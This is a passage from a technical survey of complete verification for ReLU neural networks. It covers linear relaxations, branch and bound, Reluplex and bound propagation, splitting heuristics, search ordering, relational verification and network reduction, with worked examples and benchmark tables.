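y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

This improves on the bound of 4 we got by treating each unit separately, but it is still too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5.

A tighter relaxation would settle this query without any branching. The triangle ignores how p depends on the unit's inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derive the tightest relaxation of a single ReLU in terms of its inputs, when each input has a known range. For the sum unit, it includes z ≤ 1 + x2, which is correct because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. For the difference unit, it includes z ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, the true maximum. A unit with many inputs can need exponentially many such inequalities, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues give a linear-time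 method that finds the one a candidate solution violates most, so a verifier can add them as needed.

A verifier can also use constraints that involve several ReLUs at once. Doing this for every unit takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, do it only for a small number of selected units. They added the method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on robustness queries for handwritten digits. It solved 49% more queries and reduced the run time by 17%. But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time relaxation can be exact for every query, so a complete verifier needs a way to continue when its bound is too loose.

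### Branch and bound

Branch and bound continues by splitting the problem in two and computing a new bound for each half. As Shmuel and Katz point out, common queries can be rewritten so that the network has one output and the forbidden set contains its positive values. In the example, this output is y − 2.5. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start a list with one entry, the partial pattern that fixes no phase.
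2. Take an entry from the list. Compute bounds on the pre-activations, replace each unstable ReLU whose phase is still open with its triangle, and maximise the output.
3. If the maximum is zero or less, or no input satisfies the constraints, discard the entry along with every pattern that completes it.
4. Otherwise, run the network on the input where the relaxation reaches its maximum. If the true output is positive, return SAT with this input as the counterexample.
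5. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU whose phase is still open. Add two entries to the list, one with this unit active and one with it inactive.
6. When the list is empty, return UNSAT.

Discarding an entry is sound because the relaxation contains every true behaviour of the network. The search must end because every split fixes one more phase. Once all the phases are fixed, no triangles are left and the linear program is exact, so either step 3 or step 4 resolves the entry. The choice of ReLU in step 5 can greatly change how many entries the search creates, but not the answer.

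The table shows the run on the two-unit example, with bounds on y itself and the property y ≤ 2.5.

| Phases fixed | Bound on y | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | split the sum unit |
| sum unit inactive | 2 | discard |
| sum unit active | 3 | split the difference unit |
| sum unit active, difference unit inactive | 2 | discard |
| both units active | 2 | discard |

With the sum unit inactive, only the difference unit contributes to y. Its triangle gives y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. With the sum unit active, the bound is

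y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1

and reaches 3 at x1 = x2 = 1. The true output there is 2, so this input is not a counterexample. The error comes entirely from the difference unit, whose pre-activation is 0 at this point, where its triangle is loosest. Splitting that unit removes the error.

The search used five entries, and its three leaves cover all four patterns because the bound for an inactive sum unit holds whether the difference unit is active or inactive. This saves nothing in such a small example, since checking each pattern separately takes only four linear programs. In a larger network, discarding an entry with k open unstable units can remove up to 2^k patterns.

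The amount of search needed also depends on the property. For y ≤ 3.5, the first bound proves the property, so the verifier never splits. For the false property y ≤ 1.9, the first relaxation reaches its maximum on the edge x1 = 1. The network outputs 2 everywhere on that edge, so the verifier finds a counterexample immediately.

### From Reluplex to bound propagation on GPUs

Early attempts at verification passed the whole network to a general-purpose SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas containing arithmetic. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) explains that every ReLU adds an "or" to the formula, between its active and inactive cases. The number of combinations grew so quickly that this approach had worked only for networks with fewer than ten neurons.

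Reluplex postpones the choice between the two cases. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, and treats each unit's pre-activation p and output z as separate variables. As Wu and colleagues describe it, Reluplex first finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, without requiring that z = ReLU(p). It then looks for ReLUs that violate this equation, such as one with p = −1 and z = 1. It repairs the mismatch by setting z to 0 or p to 1, and simplex then adjusts the other variables to satisfy the linear constraints again. Reluplex splits on a ReLU's phase only after repairing that ReLU 20 times. Many ReLUs never reach this limit, so the search never considers their two phases separately. Kuper and colleagues report that Reluplex could verify networks ten times larger than earlier methods could, including the collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu.

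Waiting to branch is not always best. For networks with at most ten inputs, Wu and colleagues ran Marabou, which also implements the Reluplex procedure, with a limit of one repair instead of 20. They chose this limit by testing different settings on a small part of their benchmarks.

MILP solvers do the same kind of search. They branch by setting one d to 0 or 1, which fixes a phase, and compute bounds by letting the other d variables vary between 0 and 1, which gives the triangles. The verifier α,β-CROWN still uses a MILP formulation for smaller networks.

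For larger networks, solving a linear program for every entry takes too long. Bound propagation is a faster alternative, which Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe as a backward pass through the network. It starts with the formula for the output and replaces each ReLU's output z with a linear function of its pre-activation. To get an upper bound, it uses the upper side of the triangle if z has a positive coefficient and a linear lower bound on z if the coefficient is negative. The pass ends with a linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over a box is easy to find because each input can be set to one end of its range. The bound y ≤ x1 + 2 came from a backward pass of this kind.

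The lower bound on z can use any α between 0 and 1, because ReLU(p) ≥ α·p holds for all of them. The choice can greatly affect the lower bound on y. In the example, α = 1 for both units gives y ≥ 2·x1, which can be as low as −2, while α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, the true minimum. α,β-CROWN improves the values of α with gradient ascent.

Fixing a phase replaces the unit's triangle with an exact equation, which bound propagation handles easily. It also restricts the inputs to those for which p has the right sign, but an ordinary backward pass loses this information because it maximises over the entire box. The β part of α,β-CROWN restores it with a multiplier β ≥ 0. If a unit is inactive, p ≤ 0, so the term −β·p is zero or positive. Adding this term to the function we want to maximise cannot lower that function on any input that belongs to the case, so the maximum over the box is still a valid upper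 bound, and a well-chosen β makes it smaller. For an active unit, the term is +β·p.

The three-unit example, where the third unit has the pre-activation x1 − 0.5, shows the effect. When the sum and difference units are both inactive, the third must be inactive too. Over the whole square, however, x1 − 0.5 can be as high as 0.5, so a plain backward pass would treat the third unit as unstable. Giving both phase constraints the multiplier β = 1/2 yields

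x1 − 0.5 ≤ x1 − 0.5 − (x1 + x2)/2 − (x1 − x2)/2 = −0.5

The pre-activation is therefore always negative, and the verifier can rule out the impossible pattern without solving a linear program.

In a deeper network, the program adds the term to the other coefficients of p when the backward pass reaches the term's layer, which takes very little extra work. It then adjusts the multipliers with gradient steps. Every nonnegative β gives a sound bound, so the program can stop at any time. If it stops too early when every phase is fixed, the bound may still be too loose, and a complete verifier then has to solve the linear program exactly. The backward pass is mostly matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for many entries at once.

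### Splitting the input instead

A verifier can also split the range of an input. Halving the range produces two smaller input boxes, each with tighter pre-activation bounds and sometimes fewer unstable units.

In the two-unit example, splitting x1 at 0 gives an upper bound on y of 4/3 for the half with negative x1 and 8/3 for the other half. The second bound is above 2.5, so the verifier splits that half again at x1 = 0.5, which gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4. This proves y ≤ 2.5 with five boxes, the same as the number of entries in the phase search.

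If the property is y ≤ 2, the exact maximum, the phase search still proves it with the same five entries, because the bound in every leaf is at most 2. Input splitting with the triangle relaxation never proves it. Any box that contains the corner (1, 1), however small, also contains inputs on both sides of the diagonal x1 = x2, so the difference unit is unstable there and its triangle allows y to be slightly above 2. Marabou avoids this problem because it can run the full Reluplex procedure inside each box.

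Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of split in Marabou by using each to divide queries among eight processor cores. They also ran Marabou on a single core without dividing the queries. Each query had a time limit of one hour.

| Networks | Inputs | Queries | Solved on one core | Solved with input splits | Solved with ReLU splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 180 | 141 | 175 | 170 |
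| TinyTaxiNet (aircraft position from camera images) | 128 or 2,048 | 200 | 175 | 144 | 181 |
| MNIST | 784 | 300 | 151 | 97 | 203 |

Input splitting was slightly better on ACAS Xu. On the image networks, it solved fewer queries with eight cores than Marabou did with one, because a single input has little influence when there are hundreds. If a pre-activation is the sum of 784 inputs between −1 and 1, it ranges from −784 to 784, and halving the range of one input moves one of these limits by only 1. In the two-unit example, the same split raises the lower limits of both pre-activations from −2 to −1.

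Input splitting is therefore better when there are few inputs and each affects many units, as in controllers with a handful of state variables. PyRAT's developers accordingly split inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks. CORA, developed at the Technical University of Munich, splits both at once.

### Which verifiers lead, and on what networks

α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, had also won the 2025 competition, with 1,566.9 points out of a possible 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. All three tools use branch and bound in some form, though NeuralSAT also records combinations of phases that it has ruled out. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on bound propagation with branch and bound on GPUs. PyRAT came third on a machine without one.

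The table shows how many queries each of the three solved correctly on six of the 2025 benchmarks. The parameters are the network's weights and biases.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Queries | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve (control) | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 185 |
| CORA (images) | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 180 | 153 | 152 | 148 |
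| CIFAR-100 (images) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 129 | 112 | 86 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 175 | 153 | 103 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | about 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | not entered | 14 |

The organisers set a limit of 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu query, some of which had originally taken days. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet results probably understate what the tools can do on networks of this size, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, had removed the images that plain bound propagation could verify without branching.

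On CIFAR-100, NNV received credit for 190 queries, more than α,β-CROWN did. The organisers also scored the results under a second rule, which accepted counterexamples that missed the forbidden set by up to one millionth. Under that rule, 19 of NNV's 190 answers were wrong. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain both the high count and the errors.

The results also cover nnenum, a path-enumeration verifier that grew out of the star-set program of Bak and colleagues and now combines enumeration with coarser relaxations. It solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries, but only 23 of the 180 in the CORA benchmark, whose networks have seven layers of 250 units and hundreds of inputs. nnenum ran without a GPU, which may account for part of this gap.

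### Solving time and unfixed ReLUs

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every query on VGGNet16 but left 27 unsolved in the CORA benchmark, whose networks are more than 100 times smaller. Some VGGNet16 queries change only one pixel, which probably leaves most ReLUs stable. Kuper and colleagues found that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones, although they give no measurements.

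The number of ReLUs whose phase the verifier cannot fix in advance is a better guide, because only those can add branches. The generator for the competition's Relusplitter benchmark makes queries harder by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units. For example, a unit whose pre-activation p always lies between 0 and 2 is stable and outputs p. The expression 1 + ReLU(p − 1) − ReLU(1 − p) also equals p, but both of its ReLUs are unstable.

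Li and Nguyen, who proposed the benchmark, started from four existing sets of queries, including ACAS Xu, and tripled the time limit for the rewritten versions. α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the 220 queries, PyRAT 77 and nnenum 24. These totals combine original and rewritten queries, so we can't tell from them how much the rewriting slowed each tool. A rewriting like the one above also changes the total number of ReLUs, because it adds a unit.

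Wu and colleagues kept the networks the same and changed only how many phases were fixed before the search. Their preprocessing method, iterative propagation, takes each ReLU whose phase is not yet fixed, assumes one phase, and gives the solver a few seconds to show that no counterexample has that phase. If the solver succeeds, any counterexample must have the opposite phase, so the verifier can fix the ReLU to that opposite phase. Fixing it is sound even if the ReLU is unstable over the input set.

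The experiment used 120 queries, 40 each from ACAS Xu, TinyTaxiNet and MNIST. With more preprocessing time per ReLU, fewer units remained unfixed and the run time fell. The total number of ReLUs stayed the same, so it cannot explain the drop. Because preprocessing itself takes time, spending more than eight seconds per ReLU was no longer worthwhile. In the main comparison of 680 queries, preprocessing with two seconds per ReLU raised the number of properties proved from 458 to 463 but lowered the number of counterexamples found from 101 to 99.

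## Which ReLU should a verifier split first?

Splitting a poorly chosen ReLU can make branch and bound create exponentially more entries than splitting a good one. Suppose we add ten inputs, x3 to x12, each between −1 and 1, to the two-unit example and subtract the ReLU of each one from the output. The largest output is still 2, and the first relaxation still gives a bound of 3, because none of the new terms can be positive. A verifier that splits the sum unit and then the difference unit proves y ≤ 2.5 with five entries, as before.

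If the verifier splits the ten new units first, none of those splits improves the bound, which stays at 3 in both halves. After ten levels there are 1,024 entries, and each still needs the splits on the sum and difference units. The whole search takes 6,143 entries, and each further unit of this kind would roughly double that number.

A well-chosen split can also fix the phases of other ReLUs. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) describes a network whose two units have the pre-activations 2·x1 and x1 − x2, where x2 is never negative. If the first unit is inactive, x1 is at most zero. Then x1 − x2 is also at most zero, so the second unit outputs zero and the verifier doesn't need to split it.

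### Estimating what a split will gain

The most accurate rule would try splitting each unstable ReLU, bound both halves and compare the results. With thousands of unstable ReLUs this takes too long, so verifiers use scores they can compute quickly.

BaBSR, which Bunel and colleagues published in 2020, takes its estimate from the backward pass that produced the current bound. Suppose the pass reaches a unit whose pre-activation p lies between l and u, and whose output z has the coefficient c. If c is positive, the pass replaces z with the upper side of the triangle:

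z ≤ s·p + t, where s = u/(u − l) and t = −u·l/(u − l)

This adds c·t to the constant part of the bound. The unit's bias b, which is part of p, adds another c·s·b. A split removes the approximation. In the inactive half the unit contributes nothing, so the constant falls by

c·t + c·s·b

In the active half z equals p, so the bias still contributes c·b and the constant falls by

c·t + c·s·b − c·b

A verifier can use the smaller of these two numbers as the score, since it has to prove both halves. If c is negative, the pass uses a line through the origin instead of the upper side, and the term c·t drops out. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that each score takes constant time to compute because all the quantities are available once the pass has finished.

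In the enlarged example, all biases are zero. The sum and difference units have c = 1 and t = 1, which gives each a score of 1. The ten other units have c = −1 and a score of 0, so BaBSR splits them last.

The estimate can be wrong because it covers only the constant part of the bound. In the original two-unit example, splitting the sum unit lowers the bound from 3 to 2 in the inactive half, as predicted, but leaves it at 3 in the active half. In the active half, the formula changes from x1 + 2 to 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, so the constant falls by 1, but the input terms can now reach 2 instead of 1.

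Filtered smart branching (FSB), which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2021, corrects such errors for a few candidates. It shortlists the units with the highest BaBSR scores, computes the bounds that splitting each one would give for both halves, and then splits the unit with the best result. α,β-CROWN uses this rule.

Marabou uses its own rule, called pseudo-impact. Because Marabou treats p and z as separate variables, it can measure how far a tentative solution is from satisfying each ReLU. When z ≥ 0 and z ≥ p, the error is the smaller of z and z − p, which is zero exactly when z = ReLU(p). The sum of these errors over all units is called the sum of infeasibilities, and the solver tries to reduce it to zero by changing the phases it assumes. Marabou keeps a running estimate of how strongly each unit affects this sum and splits the unit with the largest estimate. In the two-unit example,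 the relaxed solution at x1 = x2 = 1 has a sum of infeasibilities of 1, all of it from the difference unit.

A simpler rule, polarity, is to split first the units whose pre-activation range is most balanced around zero. A verifier using it would split a unit that ranges from −1 to 1 before one that ranges from −0.1 to 2.

None of these rules is best on every network. In the Marabou experiments of *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, BaBSR solved 183 of 500 queries on a digit classifier with 20 layers of 20 units, and pseudo-impact solved 130. On a classifier with two layers of 256 units, pseudo-impact solved 405 and BaBSR solved 370.

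### Looking two splits ahead

Lookahead branching, published in July 2026, extends the trial splits of FSB to a second level:

1. Shortlist some unstable units with a quick score.
2. For each candidate, simulate the split and propagate bounds in both halves.
3. Split each half once more, on a unit chosen by an ordinary rule, and propagate bounds again.
4. Combine the results into one score for the candidate and restore the solver's previous state.
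5. Split the candidate with the best score.

In Marabou, the score depends on how many unstable units become fixed. If a split fixes a units in one half and b in the other, its score is

a·b / (a + b + 1)

A split that fixes nine units in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8, while one that fixes five in each scores about 2.3. Balanced splits score higher because an UNSAT proof has to cover both halves. The version for α,β-CROWN uses improvements in the bounds instead of the number of fixed units. It applies the same balance formula to the scores of the two halves, multiplies the result by 0.5, and adds the score of the first split.

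Simulating splits takes time, so both verifiers do it only near the top of the search, where a bad split duplicates the most work. Marabou tests 10 candidates at each of the first five levels, and α,β-CROWN tests 15 in each of its first five rounds. Both then return to their usual rules. The simulated splits can also show that other units have only one possible phase, which Marabou keeps as a lemma.

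The table shows how many queries Marabou solved within 30 minutes each. The NAP queries use activation patterns as specifications, and NN4Sys contains networks from computer systems.

| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, 20 layers of 20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
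| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

The paper's headline figure of 57% comes from the largest gain, from 30 to 47 solved queries on NAP. This gain depends heavily on the settings, since Marabou solved only 36 of these queries with lookahead on four, six or eight levels instead of five. On the digit classifiers the gains are small, and in two cases Marabou solved slightly fewer queries with lookahead than without it.

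Lookahead helps most when the search is long. On one hard NN4Sys query, seven seconds of simulation cut the total time from 538 seconds to 66, but on an easy NAP query, simulation raised the total time from 0.22 seconds to 2.48.

The comparison in α,β-CROWN is stricter because the baseline, FSB, already simulates one level. On six image classifiers, lookahead solved 413 of the UNSAT queries that needed branching, and FSB solved 411. The average time per solved query fell by 8% to 22%, depending on the network.

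### Learning the choice from earlier queries

Verifying a network often involves many related queries. Swisa and Katz use the first few to train a splitting rule for the rest. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its choices according to the rewards. Each action selects a ReLU and one of its phases. The program takes as input each candidate's bounds, its scores under existing rules, the depth of the search, and the number of ReLUs whose phase is still open.

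The reward arrives once the verifier has finished all the work below a split. If k units were open before the split, the search below it can need at most 2^k − 1 splits, including that one. The reward is

−(splits actually made) / (2^k − 1)

With ten open units, a split that leads to three splits in total gets a reward of about −0.003, and one that leads to all 1,023 possible splits gets −1. A constant penalty of −1 per split had not guided training well enough. Training from scratch also took too long, so the program first imitates existing rules and then explores on its own.

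Swisa and Katz tested the result in Marabou on the ACAS Xu networks, with a one-hour limit per query. They trained one program for the standard safety properties of all 45 networks and another for robustness queries on a single network. Each training run took about two hours and used about 5% of the queries. The averages in the table count every unsolved query as one hour.

| Splitting rule | Safety queries solved, of 170 | Average time | Robustness queries solved, of 2,970 | Average time |
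|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 s | 2,848 | 328 s |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 s | 2,794 | 377 s |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 s | 2,826 | 349 s |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 s | 2,407 | 750 s |

The largest reported time saving, 56%, is relative to pseudo-impact on the robustness queries. Polarity is a much stronger baseline on those queries, and the learned rule was only 6% faster than it. Over 2,970 queries, this still saves about 17 hours, far more than the training took. The learned rule also solved 22 more robustness queries than polarity, 21 of them UNSAT. It used slightly more solver iterations on average, so shorter searches cannot explain the time saved.

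All four rules used pseudo-impact for the first three splits, so the experiment did not test the choices at the top of the search. It also covered only networks with five inputs and 300 units. Swisa and Katz leave to future work whether a learned rule would work on other network architectures.

### Choosing which entry to open next

A verifier also has to choose which entry on its list to work on next. This choice matters mainly for SAT queries, because the verifier can stop as soon as it finds one counterexample. To return UNSAT, it has to discard every entry, and the order does not change how many there are, provided that the splitting rule depends only on the entry itself.

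Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, therefore open the entries that seem most likely to contain a counterexample first. For an entry that the bound could not settle, their verifier, Oliva, computes

suspiciousness = λ·k/K + (1 − λ)·e/e_max

Here k is the number of phases the entry fixes, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, e is the amount by which the bound exceeds the property's limit, and e_max is the largest such excess. For the property y ≤ 2.5, an entry with a bound of 3 has e = 0.5. A large excess leaves more room for a real violation. An excess that remains after many splits is also more likely to reflect a real violation, because less of it can come from the relaxation.

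The greedy version starts at the root and, at every split, moves to the half with the higher suspicion score until it reaches an unsplit entry. It splits that entry, bounds the two new ones and passes the higher of their scores back up to the root. A second version is based on simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts unpromising steps at first but fewer as it runs. This version sometimes picks a half at random, which protects it against misleading scores.

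The tests used 690 robustness queries on five image classifiers with 512 to 6,756 ReLUs, and a time limit of 1,000 seconds. Zhang and colleagues chose the size of the allowed image changes so that every query needed branching. Their main baseline computes the same bounds and follows the same splitting rule, but opens entries in the order it created them. The greedy version solved 539 queries and the baseline solved 276. The largest reported speed-up was 80 times, and the median was 2.2. Nearly all the gain came from SAT queries, and running times on UNSAT queries were about the same.

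Opening entries in order of creation is a weak baseline for SAT queries because it finishes each level before going deeper. In path enumeration, Bak and colleagues had already solved many more such queries by switching to depth-first search. Oliva's formula gives similar speed-ups over a wide range of settings, averaging between 3.4 and 4.7 times on a sample of 25 queries for values of λ from 0 to 1.

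α,β-CROWN solved 307 of the 690 queries and NeuralSAT 343. The test machine had an eight-core processor, though, and α,β-CROWN is built for GPUs. It also normally runs an attack that searches for counterexamples directly before it starts to branch. Ordering the entries can help only with the counterexamples that such an attack misses.

### Fixing several phases at once

The verifier cannot stop early on UNSAT queries, so it has to save time in a different way. Along a single path down the search, each entry fixes one more phase than the last. The bounds near the top are too loose to prove the property, but from some depth onwards they prove it. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the depth of the first proved entry the path's verdict boundary. Ordinary branch and bound computes a bound at every depth until it reaches this boundary.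 The paper's verifier, BMiner, skips entries by fixing several phases at once, choosing the units that score highest under a rule based on FSB.

One version uses exponential search. It tries 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on additional phases until the bound proves the property, then finds the exact boundary by repeatedly halving the remaining interval. If the boundary is at depth 20, ordinary branch and bound computes 21 bounds. Exponential search computes 11, with seven at depths 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and four between 16 and 32.

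The other version predicts the boundary from how fast the bound improves. If the bound exceeds the limit by 2.0 at the root and by 1.2 after four phases, each phase has reduced the excess by 0.2 on average. At that rate the remaining 1.2 would take six more phases, so the next attempt is at depth 10. On two queries that Ren and colleagues examined closely, paths with boundaries between depths 16 and 40 needed about 11 bounds with exponential search and about six with prediction.

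When BMiner proves an entry at depth b, it adds b new entries to its list, each of which keeps the first few phases of the path and reverses the next. Together with the proved entry, these cover every activation pattern, so the method is sound. It remains sound even when fixing a phase loosens the bound, which can happen in α,β-CROWN because it optimises the slopes of its relaxation afresh for each entry. The bound never loosened on 97% to 99% of paths in four of the five networks tested, and on 72% of paths in the fifth.

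Skipping can remove at most about half of the bounds in a given search, because a search with n final entries has n − 1 entries above them, and each final entry needs its own bound. The measured savings are consistent with this limit. On 500 robustness queries, the predictive version took 17% to 29% less time on average than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. On individual queries, it ranged from 45% less time to 17% more. Exponential search saved only about 4%.

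Ren and colleagues also ran Oliva on the same queries. The table adds up the results for the five networks.

| Verifier | UNSAT proved | SAT found |
|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 |
| BMiner, exponential search | 366 | 8 |
| BMiner, prediction | 373 | 12 |

Oliva found the most counterexamples but proved the fewest properties. Its lower UNSAT count probably comes from its different bounding method, since the order in which it opens entries cannot explain it. BMiner's gains on UNSAT queries are modest, and it can help less on SAT queries because an entry that contains a counterexample cannot be proved, so the path to such an entry has no verdict boundary to find.

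### Splitting on the difference between two runs

The queries so far each concern one run of the network, but a relational query compares two runs. Global robustness, for example, requires that any two inputs in a given region that differ by at most ε produce outputs that differ by at most δ. A controller with this property never reacts sharply to a small change in its sensor readings.

A verifier can handle such a query by bounding the difference between the outputs of two copies of the network. Each ReLU has a pre-activation p in one copy and p′ in the other, with outputs z and z′. Let Δp = p − p′ and Δz = z − z′. A ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference, so Δz lies between 0 and Δp.

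If Δp can have either sign, the possible pairs (Δp, Δz) form two triangles that meet at the origin. A linear relaxation has to enclose both triangles and the space between them. For example, if Δp lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the relaxation that Fukuda and colleagues use allows a Δz of up to 0.1 when Δp is zero, although equal pre-activations always give equal outputs.

The verifier can remove this error by splitting on the sign of Δp. It adds Δp ≥ 0 to one entry and Δp ≤ 0 to the other, just as an ordinary split adds p ≥ 0 or p ≤ 0. Each entry then needs only one triangle. In a small example by Fukuda and colleagues, splitting a single phase bounds the difference between the outputs between −0.15 and 0.15. Splitting on the corresponding Δp raises the lower bound to −0.067.

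Splitting only on differences does not make a verifier complete, because Δz can still lie anywhere in its triangle even when the sign of every Δp is known. Fixing the phases of both copies makes the problem linear. A verifier could choose between the two kinds of split at each step, but Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, splits only differences. It selects them with an extended version of BaBSR that estimates how much each split would tighten the bound on the output difference.

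Fukuda and colleagues' experiments, published in August 2026, cover 817 global robustness queries. They first ran RaVeN, an earlier method without branching. The last two columns of the table show how many more queries branching solved. For phase splits, the table gives the better of the two versions they tested.

| Benchmark | Queries | RaVeN alone | Added by phase splits | Added by difference splits (SABRE) |
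|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 27 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 8 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 31 | 23 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

The choice of difference also matters. On ACAS Xu, SABRE added 67 queries with its own rule for picking differences, but only 44 when it picked them at random.

Phase splits did better on CIFAR-10, and the size of ε explains much of this. With ε = 1/256, phase splits added 16 queries and difference splits added 5. With ε = 3/256, phase splits added 4 and difference splits added 8. When the two inputs are very close, Δp has a narrow range and the relaxation of the difference is already fairly tight, so splitting it gains little. The CIFAR-10 network also has many more unstable ReLUs than the other convolutional networks, so more of the error is in the single runs,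 where phase splits can remove it.

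## What is gained when a ReLU keeps one phase over the whole input set?

A stable ReLU either outputs its pre-activation unchanged or outputs zero over the whole input set, so a verifier never needs to split it, and it adds no relaxation error to the bounds. As *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out, the worst case for a network with U unstable ReLUs grows as 2^U, so stabilising ten more units divides it by 1,024.

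### How bounds reveal stable units

The simplest way to bound a pre-activation is interval arithmetic. For the upper bound, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by the largest value of its input and each negative weight by the smallest, then adds the results and the bias. For the lower bound, it swaps the largest and smallest values. The verifier repeats this layer by layer, and any unit whose range does not cross zero is stable.

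Interval arithmetic can miss stable units because it treats a unit's inputs as if they varied independently. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one input x between 0 and 1 and two units whose pre-activations are x + 2 and 2 − x. Their outputs lie between 2 and 3 and between 1 and 2. If a unit in the next layer adds these outputs and subtracts 3.5, interval arithmetic gives its pre-activation a range from −0.5 to 1.5, so it looks unstable. But the first two units are always active, so their outputs always add up to 4 and the true pre-activation is 0.5 for every x.

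Xiao and colleagues improve interval arithmetic by inserting the formulas of always-active units before computing the range, which lets terms in the same variable cancel. Linear programs give even tighter bounds but take longer. On one digit classifier, plain interval arithmetic labelled an average of 70 units in the third hidden layer as unstable, compared with 43 for the improved version and 32 for the verifier's linear programs. In the first layer, all three methods found the same 61 units because the pixels vary independently.

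No method is likely to find every stable ReLU quickly. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) shows that checking whether a ReLU is stable is NP-hard. The argument adds a ReLU after the network's output, so the output becomes the new ReLU's pre-activation. If the output is positive on some test input, the new ReLU is stable exactly when the output is never negative. A fast test for stability would therefore also answer the verification query of whether the output is ever negative.

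If a verifier fails to detect that a unit is stable, it may split the unit and spend time on a phase that no input produces. This slows the verifier down but does not make it unsound.

### Removing stable units before the search

Zhong and colleagues use stable units to build a smaller network, called REDNet, which the verifier then checks instead of the original. The construction works as follows:

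1. Rewrite the network as a plain sequence of affine and ReLU layers.
2. Bound every pre-activation over the query's input set by bound propagation, and mark the stable units.
3. Start with the last hidden layer and delete its always-inactive units.
4. Merge its always-active units into a smaller group, with one new unit for each unit of the next layer. Each new unit computes everything that the old ones contributed to that next unit.
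5. Move back one layer and repeat steps 3 and 4.

One worked example uses a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, five ReLUs and two outputs. One ReLU is always inactive, three are always active and one is unstable. Together, the three active units contribute x1 − x2 + 1 to the first output and 3·x1 + x2 + 7 to the second, so two new units can replace them. The first expression can be as low as −1, and a ReLU would cut off its negative values, so the method adds 1 before the ReLU and subtracts 1 afterwards. The reduced network has three ReLUs instead of five.

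Deleting the three active units would save two more, but the inputs would then need connections that skip a layer, which some verifiers cannot handle. Merging is more effective when it starts at the last hidden layer and works backwards, because the number of new units depends on the size of the next layer. An image classifier may have only ten outputs, so hundreds of active units in its last hidden layer can be merged into ten.

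The reduced network gives the same output as the original on every input in the query's set, since each step replaces an expression with an equal one. UNSAT answers and counterexamples for the reduced network therefore also hold for the original, apart from rounding errors. Outside that set the two networks can differ, so each query needs its own reduction.

A reduction can remove more units if the smaller network doesn't have to match the original exactly. In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) merge units with similar values and add an interval that covers the resulting error. A proof on the reduced network still holds for the original, but a violation found on the reduced network may come from the added interval and not occur in the original.

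Zhong and colleagues tested their exact reduction on 359 robustness queries for 12 image classifiers, after removing queries with known counterexamples. The reduced networks were 10.6 times smaller on average and 95 times smaller in the best case. With a limit of 300 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN proved 346 properties on the reduced networks and 335 on the originals. On average, it was 1.52 times as fast on the reduced networks. The table shows four of the networks, with times averaged over the queries that α,β-CROWN solved on both the original and reduced versions.

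| Network | ReLUs | ReLUs after reduction | Time on original | Time on reduced network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,536 | 992 | 100.5 s | 89.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 14,436 | 7,607 | 39.3 s | 30.8 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 48,064 | 3,251 | 43.3 s | 26.2 s |
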